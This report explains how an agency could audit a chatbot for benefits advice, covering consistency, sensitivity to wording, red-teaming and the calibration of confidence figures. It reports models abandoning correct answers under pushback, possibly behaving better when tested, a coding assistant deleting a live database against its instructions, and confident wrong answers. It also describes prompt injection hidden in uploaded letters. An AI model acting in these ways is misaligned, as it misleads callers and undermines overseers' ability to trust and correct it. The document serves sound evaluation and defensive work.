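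Despite the title, Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The main problems were that models repeatedly presented outdated information as current and rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A benefits service could easily make both errors, and it could give the same wrong answers every time.

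Asking a question daily doesn't show why the answer changed. The answer may vary by chance, the provider may have altered the model, or the chatbot may have found different web pages. The agency can narrow down the cause by asking each question five times in one afternoon and repeating the set every week. If the five answers agree each afternoon but differ between weeks, something in the service or its sources has probably changed.

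### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether the problem disappears as models improve, using 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures. The table lists the main ones.

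| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources | For outcomes, the average of (2*p* − 1)² |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy under the change divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the system's confidence indicates when it will succeed | 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
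| Safety | How often the system breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The team left safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. A system that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, with maximum severity each time, still scores 0.99 on safety.

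The robustness formula measures a system only against its own original accuracy, so a less accurate system can score higher. A service whose accuracy falls from 92% to 85% under rewording scores 0.92, while one that falls from 50% to 49% scores 0.98. The agency should therefore publish both accuracy figures along with their ratio.

The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

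Each agent did every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the team set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero, so any remaining variation had other causes, such as rounding in the calculations or the load on the provider's servers. The team also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, written by another model. In further runs, it injected tool faults with a probability of 20% and changed the names and formats of the data that the tools returned. After each task, it asked the agents how confident they were. It also used a language model to check whether the agents had broken any rules.

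Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, even among recent models. From run to run, agents usually chose similar kinds of action but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

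Other dimensions improved more. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate more closely. But they did not consistently get better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, which matters to anyone who wants to use stated confidence as a warning. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well. Rewording caused more trouble, though how much varied widely between models.

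A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so a separate reliability score would be redundant. Short of that point, accuracy and consistency can move in opposite directions as a model improves. Take a model that always solves 80 tasks in 100 and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 80% and its consistency is 1. If an upgrade solves the remaining 20 tasks half the time, accuracy rises to 90% and consistency falls to 0.8 in the long run, but most users would prefer the upgrade.

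Lower consistency is therefore not always a defect, and some of the lack of progress may be due to models now sometimes solving tasks they used to fail every time. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that smaller models are more consistent because larger models have more ways to approach a task. But an organisation that automates a process still has to deal with the variation.

These effects may be larger or smaller on an advice line. The study covers two sets of tasks with one software setup for each, and the team acknowledges that its choice of measures is partly subjective. Setting the temperature to zero may also make the models look more reliable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy. The agency should therefore repeat the audit when it moves to a newer model, even if that model scores higher on accuracy.

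### When the evidence is buried among other documents

Many tests give a model only the documents it needs. In use, the advice line has to find one rule among hundreds, some of them repealed. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured the difference with 41 questions about an invented collection of finance and insurance documents. Models from six companies each answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the whole collection.

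| Model | Accuracy, relevant documents only | Accuracy, whole collection | Average tool calls per question, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 78.9% | 5.8 → 18.4 |
| Anthropic Fable 5 | 89.4% | 77.9% | 7.0 → 16.1 |
| Zhipu GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 80.5% | 9.2 → 25.7 |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 74.0% | 11.7 → 25.3 |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 67.5% | 9.8 → 22.9 |
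| Meta Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 74.0% | 12.6 → 19.9 |

Every model was less accurate with the whole collection and did more work to reach its answers. Accuracy fell most on questions that combined more facts. With the whole collection, it was between 92 and 100% on questions designed to need two linked look-ups, but between 38 and 71% on those designed to need five. A benefits question can also need several linked look-ups if the answer depends on the date of a claim, the version of the rules then in force, an earnings limit and an exception to that limit.

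The models rarely reported low confidence when they were wrong. In the harder condition, 167 wrong answers came with a confidence figure. That figure was 80 or more out of 100 for 120 of them (72%) and below 50 for only 15. When given just the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence of 90 or higher for all 123 answers, of which 83% were right.

Sánchez concludes that a user needs a "receipt" for every claim, meaning a link to the exact supporting passage that another person can open and check. A confidence figure or a citation that nobody has compared with the source doesn't provide that.

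The study has considerable limits. It has one author, who works at a company called Toryx, and it used only 41 questions. Two of them later turned out to conflict with their source documents. With all 41 questions, four of the six models showed a drop in accuracy clearly larger than chance would explain. Without the two faulty ones, only Alibaba's and Google's models did. The experiment also doesn't distinguish between a model failing to find the right document and misreading it.

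Several results depend on the grader as well. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers given with high confidence fell from 72% to about 50%. Among questions that at least one of the six models got wrong, the share that four or more got wrong fell from 47% to 14%. Sánchez therefore publishes no ranking. Confident errors remained common under every scoring, and models from different companies still tended to fail on the same questions. An agency that plans to check one model with another cannot assume that their errors are independent.

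### Whether sensitivity to wording is real

When accuracy falls after a question is reworded, the model may have misunderstood the new version, or the grader may have marked a correct answer wrong. Rewording a question often changes the wording of the answer too. If the answer key is "1 March 2027" and the grader accepts only that exact text, it will mark "the first of March next year" wrong, even though in 2026 both mean the same date.

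Sánchez provides good evidence that rigid grading can distort results. The grader in that study passed an answer only if it contained the expected text, a listed alternative or a number close enough to the right one. It failed correct answers that had a date in a different format or "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting such equivalents changed 46 answers across ten questions from wrong to right. This correction is imperfect, because a more lenient grader can only raise scores and may pass some wrong answers. The answer key for another question required a detail that the question didn't ask for, which made some models look better than others. Models from three companies sometimes included the detail and got all 12 passes, while models from the other three companies got none.

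That evidence concerns grading in general, since Sánchez did not reword the questions. Rabanser and colleagues did, and found that many models remained sensitive to wording, with modest improvements among the latest. Rigid text matching seems unlikely to explain all of this sensitivity, because many τ-bench tasks end in an action such as a refund, where the phrasing of the reply should matter less. When the team removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, accuracy rose markedly but robustness did not improve reliably, so faulty answer keys were not the main cause there.

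This measure of robustness could still exaggerate the problem a little. The formula caps the ratio at 1, so a lucky run under rewording cannot offset an unlucky one. A model-written rewording may also change a task's meaning without anyone noticing.

Translation is a more drastic kind of rewording, and the differences it produces also look real. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that models averaged 88.6% in English, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili in a test of climate knowledge by UNESCO and University College London. Those gaps probably reflect the models' weaker command of some languages more than confusion over phrasing.

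On this evidence, models are sensitive to wording, but published figures may overstate how much. The agency can measure the effect in its own service. First, a caseworker who hasn't seen any answers confirms that each reworded question means the same as the original. Caseworkers then grade both sets of answers for meaning. Suppose the automatic grader passes 92 of 100 original answers and 84 after rewording. If the caseworkers find that five of the newly failed answers are right but otherwise agree with the grader, the real drop is three points rather than the eight it measured.

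### When the user pushes back

A caller who learns that she does not qualify has a motive to object. If the answer is right, the service should keep to it when she objects, but language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

UNESCO and University College London also tested this in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models. According to Global Issues, they first simply disagreed, then claimed expertise and finally cited fabricated evidence. Every model gave way, and some ended up agreeing with falsehoods, for example by denying that carbon dioxide is the chief cause of global warming. The repeated challenges lowered accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, as reported in EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies*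 (2026).

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If 40 of 100 right answers had changed, for example, about 32 would have done so at the first objection. This matters for ordinary services because many callers will say that an answer seems wrong, while few will invent evidence.

High accuracy on first answers evidently does not protect against this problem, and an agency that tested only first answers would have missed it. The same models' makers can point to good scores on plain questions, and Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) puts accuracy in English at about 90%.

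The opposite fault is just as possible. A model that never changed its mind would do perfectly on a test that disputes only right answers, but it would be useless to a caller who had spotted a real mistake. The agency should therefore script three kinds of reply:

- a groundless objection to a right answer, which the service should reject politely
- a justified objection to a wrong answer, which it should accept
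- a new fact, such as a second child in the household, which should change the answer only if the rules make it relevant

Objections can introduce more errors than they correct. Suppose that 92 of 100 first answers are right and that a simple objection makes the service abandon a fifth of those, adding about 18 errors. Even if the same objection led it to correct all eight wrong answers, callers who pushed back would end up with about 10 more errors per 100 answers than callers who accepted the first answer.

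### Hostile inputs

Some users will try to make the service misbehave, out of curiosity or for gain. Testing for this is called red-teaming, after the military practice of having one group play the enemy. Rabanser and colleagues excluded deliberate attacks from their study, so even a high score on their measures doesn't show how well a model resists such attacks.

The agency first lists what the service must never do, such as reveal a caller's personal details or help someone write a false claim. It then gives the testers a copy of the service that contains no real callers' data, with the same access an outsider would have. Some testers should be people who did not build the service, because builders tend to try the attacks they have already prepared for. Testing may need the provider's permission under its terms of use.

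Within an agreed time, the testers can write whatever they like, change tactics and build on partial successes. They should also try prompt injection, in which a hostile instruction is hidden in material the service reads, such as an uploaded letter, rather than in the user's question. They record every attempt so that staff can repeat the successful ones after a repair.

The agency should report how many different breaches the testers found, how severe they were, and how much time and skill the first one took, rather than just a percentage. If 2 of 400 attempts succeed, the failure rate is only 0.5%, but an attacker who learns about those two can use them every time. After a repair, the testers should try variations as well as the original attack, because a filter that blocks one sentence may let through another with the same purpose.

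### What a passed audit does not show

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves a system from a pilot to full use. The agency should choose those minimums before it sees the results, and should not read too much into a pass.

By the rule of three, no failures in 100 questions is consistent with a failure rate of up to 3% among all callers' questions. Asking the same 100 questions in five wordings does not lower that limit. Red-teaming has no comparable calculation because attackers don't choose their attempts at random, so a week without a failure shows the agency only that those testers found none in that time.

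The audit also changes only one condition at a time, but failures in use may come from two conditions together. A service might answer correctly when given repealed documents, and when a caller objects, but answer wrongly when the caller objects by quoting the repealed rule. Seven conditions form 21 pairs, which is too many for a small agency to test fully, but it can test the few its callers are most likely to meet. Repealed documents combined with an objecting caller are an obvious choice.

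Stability tests miss errors that a model repeats every time. If the service gives last year's limit in all five runs and all five wordings, it scores perfectly on consistency, so the audit report must always give accuracy as well. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Once an organisation rewards good audit scores, its developers may raise the scores without fixing the underlying faults. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their own measures.

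They also cite systems whose developers had judged them capable before release. Without any attack, one coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and New York City's official chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The agency should therefore add each failure it finds in use to the next audit, along with a few rewordings of the question that caused it.

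## Getting a usable confidence figure from a closed model

The tests so far show how often the advice line is wrong, but not which answers are wrong. If 800 of next month's 10,000 answers contain an error, the agency wants a warning on those 800 and on as few of the others as possible. A confidence figure, which estimates the probability that a particular answer is right, could serve as that warning.

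A deployer can get confidence figures from a closed model in several ways, but it has to compare them with graded answers before relying on them. The figures may be too high overall, and they may also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A method can have one of these problems without the other, so the deployer needs to measure each one separately.

### Measuring whether the figures are any good

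Suppose model A answers ten questions and gets seven right. It gives 90% confidence to six answers, five of which are right, and 60% to the other four, two of which are right. Model B also gets seven right but gives 70% confidence to every answer.

Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and adds up the gaps, weighted by the size of each bin:

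ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |*a* − *c*|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a bin, *N* is the total number of answers, *a* is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and *c* is their average confidence. Model A's error is 0.6 × |0.833 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.08, and Model B's is zero. The result depends somewhat on how the tester draws the bins.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average over all answers of

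(*c* − *y*)²,

where *c* is the confidence in one answer and *y* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest when each figure equals the true probability, so exaggeration doesn't pay. Model A scores 0.19 and model B 0.21.

Discrimination is how well the figures separate right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

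AUROC = P(*c*⁺ > *c*⁻) + ½ P(*c*⁺ = *c*⁻)

Model A's seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence figure in ten pairs and ties in nine. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (10 + 4.5)/21 = 0.69. Model B's figures tie in every pair, which gives 0.5, the same as chance.

Model B is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help identify wrong answers. If the advice line's model attached 92% confidence to every answer, its calibration error would be close to zero, but the 800 wrong answers would have the same figure as the 9,200 right ones.

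Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) argues that AUROC is less useful for deployment because it depends only on the order of the figures. A model whose figures are all ten points too high has the same AUROC as one whose figures are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that researchers should put discrimination first. This second view fits the agency's problem better because staff can use graded answers to correct figures that are too high, but they cannot recover an ordering that the figures lack.

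### The available methods

| Method | Access it needs | Extra cost per answer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens | Figures cluster on a few high values and change with the wording of the request |
| Agreement among samples | Text only, with some randomness in the answers | Nine more answers, for ten samples | Misses a mistake that the model repeats |
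| Semantic entropy | As for agreement | Nine more answers and a step that groups them by meaning | Misses repeated mistakes; the grouping can also go wrong |
| Token probabilities | A provider that returns them | Almost nothing | Reflects how likely the wording is, which differs from whether the answer is true |
| Scoring by a second model | Text only | One more model call | The second model may share the mistake, and its own figures need checking |

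The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical request for a whole number from 0 to 100, where 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options.

The resulting figures tend to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 on six sets of questions, under a preregistered analysis plan. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The figures were also coarse. On one set, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models were also better calibrated on that set, with an average calibration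 error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

A deployer could ask for the confidence figure before the answer and avoid generating answers it would reject. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, trained small open models to output the figure first, using about ten tokens. Without that training, the figures were nearly useless. One model got only 13.79% of mathematics questions right, and its confidence figures had a calibration error of 0.77.

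### Asking several times and comparing the answers

The agency can put the same question to the model ten times, in separate conversations, and count how many answers agree, instead of asking the model for a number. Suppose a caller asks how much she may earn. Seven answers give one limit, two give another, and one wrongly states that there is no limit. The agency can use the majority answer's share, 70%, as a confidence figure for that answer.

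Simple text comparison would undercount the agreement, because "up to 150 a week" and "no more than 150 weekly" look different. Semantic entropy deals with this by first grouping the answers by meaning, usually with another call to a language model. It then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. For groups of 7, 2 and 1,

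*H* = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 if they all agree to ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differ.

Entropy and the size of the largest group can rank questions differently. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 0.69, which is lower than the 0.80 above and so suggests more confidence, even though the largest group has only 50% of the votes instead of 70%. The agency would have to try both measures on graded answers to see which better separates the model's wrong answers from its right ones. It also has to keep the temperature, the setting for randomness, the same throughout and above zero, because at zero nearly all answers agree whether or not they are right.

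A more serious weakness is that both methods, like the repetition tests, measure only whether the model contradicts itself. Sampling a hundred answers instead of ten wouldn't fix this. If all ten answers give last year's earnings limit, agreement is 100%, the entropy is 0, and a caller gets an outdated limit with the highest possible confidence.

Even when a model's answers vary across samples, the share that agree overstates accuracy. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found that the raw shares were too high as estimates of accuracy on questions about mathematics, academic subjects and general knowledge. Agreement among nine out of ten samples therefore doesn't mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

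The method is also expensive. With ten samples for each of the advice line's 10,000 questions, the agency would have to generate and group 100,000 answers a month. It could limit sampling to questions about amounts and deadlines, where contradictions are easy to detect and errors do callers the most harm.

### Token probabilities and second models

Some providers return the probability of each token in an answer through the API. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, their product is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Long answers tend to score low on this measure, so testers often use the average per token instead, which is 0.95 here.

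Neither number is the probability that the answer is right. A true statement can have many wordings that divide the probability among them, while a common false phrase may have a high probability. Michael and colleagues ran into another problem, which arises when the model reasons before answering. Once it has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was.

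Access to token probabilities is also shrinking. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Claude models have never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the three big model families, only OpenAI's GPT models still returned them across several releases. A deployer that builds a safeguard on token probabilities could lose it at the next upgrade.

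Losing access to token probabilities may matter less than it once would have. Hsiao used language models to judge other models' summaries and compared two kinds of score with human ratings. Earlier studies had generally favoured token probabilities, but on the GPT-5 models, stated confidence did better than scores from token probabilities on criteria where the human raters often disagreed. This result concerns the quality of summaries, though, and doesn't show which method finds more factual errors.

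The agency can get a confidence figure by sending the question, the draft answer and the relevant rule to a second model and asking how likely it is that the rule supports the answer. Hsiao improved such judgments by warning the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and telling it to argue for "true", then for "false", and then decide. On a set of tasks about whether texts are factually faithful, these additions to the instructions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. The newer models kept their accuracy under the longer instructions, while older ones lost some.

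A judge that sees only the rule the first model used cannot detect that the rule is out of date. A second model from another supplier may also miss the first model's errors, since Sánchez's audit found that models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions. A fresh call to the same model may still be worth trying. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that models assign more confidence to an answer presented as their own output than to the same answer from a user. The agency could therefore present the draft as someone else's submission and check on graded answers whether the confidence figures improve.

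### How well current models estimate their own accuracy

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, directly tests models' stated confidence. Its 200 private multiple-choice questions are split equally among spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known texts, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The team asked 15 models every question three times.

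Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse.

That baseline can mislead, because the Brier score depends on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence figures. A model that is right with probability *p* and always gives *p* as its confidence scores *p*(1 − *p*). At 67% accuracy this is 0.22, which is worse than the random guesser's score, even though the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. The last column of the table gives *p*(1 − *p*) for each model's accuracy. If a model's Brier score is lower than that, its confidence figures help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

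| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always giving its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
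| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The bottom five models did worse than the random baseline. Claude Opus 4.1's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence figures were still somewhat better than a constant. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is the alarming case, since replacing all its figures with "55%" would have cut its score by a third. It was also one of Google's newest models in the test, so a recent release date doesn't guarantee good calibration.

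Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.086, compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6. The two models had the same Brier score to three decimals because Gemini's additional correct answers offset its less informative confidence. An agency that chose a model on accuracy alone could end up with weaker warnings.

ConfidenceBench is small and asks questions that few callers would, such as what the fifth word of a chapter is. Its multiple-choice results may also not carry over to written advice. On the "unknowable" questions, the stronger models' stated confidence was about 25%, but they were right far more often, which suggests that the answer options contained clues.

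There is less evidence on the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released since those in the test. In Sánchez's audit, GPT-5.6 Sol gave confidence of 90 or more for 118 of its answers when it had to search the whole document collection. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.4%, but 81.4% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its figures more widely. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the providers' public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although the GPT-4 report had included them.

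### Why models overstate their confidence

Models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Training a model for high scores on such tests teaches it to guess.

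Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the test instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 50% means a penalty of 1 point, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9.

This explains guessing better than it explains the confidence figure a model gives when asked. But the same tests don't score stated confidence, so developers have had little reason to make it accurate.

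*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) showed that a model that predicts text well will produce some false statements even if its training data contain no errors. These false statements involve facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from its initial training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Its token probabilities can still be well calibrated at that stage. Later training reduces the false statements but can damage the calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

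Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding certain outputs. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. When they rewarded only right answers, accuracy on mathematics rose from 59% to 64%, but the calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell only from 0.34 to 0.32. On other kinds of question, the error rose from 0.47 to 0.52. Adding a penalty based on the Brier score reduced the error to 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 on other questions.

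Even then, the figures stayed clustered on a few high values. Accuracy fell by 39.1% from an easier mathematics test to a harder one, but average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the model can learn only from confidence values it produces during training. Before training, it gave a figure below 50% for fewer than 5% of its answers.

In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which shares its title with the 2025 paper, Vempala goes further and argues that later training destroys calibration. That seems too strong as a general rule. The model that Wang and colleagues started from was already badly overconfident, and rewarding right answers mostly failed to correct this. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the reasoning models were better calibrated than the chat models, even though developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to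 build reasoning models. Either way, the agency cannot retrain a closed model, so it should expect the confidence figures to be too high and plan to correct them.

### The case for honest doubt

Unless a confidence figure separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, a service that uses it to reduce errors must also withhold some right answers. In May 2026, Yona and colleagues found that the AUROC of published methods on realistic factual questions mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, reported an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of models and tasks. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%, declining the least certain questions to cut errors to 5% also withheld 52% of the right answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

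Providers rarely accept such losses, so their models answer anyway. Yona and colleagues propose that a model give its uncertain answers but word them as uncertain, and that "hallucination" refer only to errors presented with confidence. The expressed doubt must be faithful, meaning that it matches how likely the model is to contradict itself if asked again. They argue that this is achievable in principle because the model's words need only match its internal state, while telling truth from error would require a match with the outside world.

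They answer three objections themselves:

- Work on expressing doubt could draw effort away from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that the two complement each other and that developers have strong incentives to improve knowledge anyway.
- Users may prefer decisive answers. They reply that doubt can be local, attached to one date or one line of code, and that creative writing doesn't need it.
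- Models may contain a usable signal of truth that better methods could extract. They doubt that such a signal exists for the whole range of obscure facts, but they regard the search as worthwhile.

The third objection has some merit, because the simulation shows only what follows from today's AUROC values. Kalai and colleagues also point out that errors are not strictly inevitable. A system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The trade-off therefore depends on how much usefulness a service's operator is willing to give up, and a benefits advice line can give up more than a general chatbot.

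For the agency, the greater difficulty is that faithful doubt doesn't reveal mistakes the model makes repeatedly. A model that gives last year's limit ten times out of ten will faithfully express confidence in a wrong answer. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues provide evidence that the gap between agreement and accuracy is large. When they trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its own level of agreement across samples, much as the faithful approach would, its calibration error on familiar kinds of question was between 0.23 and 0.40. When they trained it to state the accuracy they had measured at each level of agreement, the error was between 0.04 and 0.08.

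The new definition could also mislead a deployer. If a hedged error no longer counts as a hallucination, the reported hallucination rate can fall while callers receive just as many wrong benefit amounts. The agency's target covers all wrong answers, however cautiously they are worded. Training a model to express doubt that matches its actual uncertainty is a reasonable goal for developers and would give the agency a better signal, but the agency would still need to check the amounts against the benefit rules.

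### Correcting the figures with graded answers

Recalibration replaces each confidence figure with the accuracy that staff have measured for such figures. The agency needs no access to the model for this, only graded answers. Suppose it takes 1,000 answers to its tuning questions and finds the following:

| Confidence the model gives | Answers | Right | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 672 | 96% |
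| 95% | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| 80% | 100 | 72 | 72% |

From then on, the service treats "99%" as 96%, "95%" as 88% and "80%" as 72%. This reduces the calibration error on these 1,000 answers from 0.043 to zero, but only because the corrections were calculated from the same answers. The agency should therefore measure the error of the corrected figures on the separate final test questions. The 72% figure for the smallest group is also uncertain, since 72 right answers out of 100 is consistent with a true rate between about 63 and 80%. With more data, staff can fit a smooth rising curve instead of using three steps.

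The same procedure works for the other methods. Staff can look up how often the majority answer was right when seven samples out of ten agreed, or when the entropy was near 0.80, and use that share as the confidence figure.

Recalibration doesn't change the order of the confidence figures, so it doesn't change discrimination. In this example, AUROC is 0.71 both before and after. Of the 80 wrong answers, 28 are in the top group and now have a confidence figure of 96%. That figure is correct for the group as a whole, but it can't be used to tell which 28 answers are wrong.

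The correction also holds only for questions like those in the sample. Michael and colleagues showed why with a test that varied only in difficulty. Given a person's sex and current age, models had to predict the age at which the person would die and state how likely the prediction was to be within a certain number of years. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. Average confidence rose from 34.2% with a margin of one year to 80.5% with a margin of 20 years, while the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%. Confidence changed too little with difficulty, so it was too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

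Across all the question sets, confidence was 9 points too high on average. Subtracting 9 points everywhere would have left the hard predictions overconfident by about 16 points and made the easy ones even more underconfident.

Training a model to give corrected figures has the same limit. Steyvers and colleagues reduced GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on school mathematics from 0.75 to 0.04. On new subjects the gains were smaller, from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions and from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical ones. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18.

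A new benefit could cause this kind of failure on the advice line overnight. If only 80% of the answers about it are right but the model still gives 99% for most of them, the service will keep treating them as 96% reliable until staff grade some. The agency should grade a fresh sample and redo the table whenever the rules, the model or its instructions change. It should also check each language separately, because a correction based mostly on the main language may be wrong for the other.

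### What the model's internals would add

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) gives some idea of what users miss when they can't see inside a model. The researchers worked with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict news events. They built a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside the model while it works and estimates whether its answer will turn out right. They trained the probe on earlier answers with known outcomes and left the model itself unchanged.

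The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right only 70% of the time. The probe was also better calibrated on two new sources of questions, though both methods did worse on one of them. The team found larger differences in two general-purpose models: 0.054 for the probe against 0.287 for stated confidence in GLM-4.7-Flash, and 0.102 against 0.255 in GLM-4.5-Air.

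These gaps exaggerate how much an outsider loses without access to the model's internals. The probe, unlike the stated figures, had the benefit of graded answers, so part of its advantage comes from the kind of correction the agency can make itself. On the forecasting model, both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so using the internals improved the scale of the figures but not their ability to pick out errors. In a further test on mathematics, with a model the team had trained for good calibration, stated confidence after recalibration had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe.

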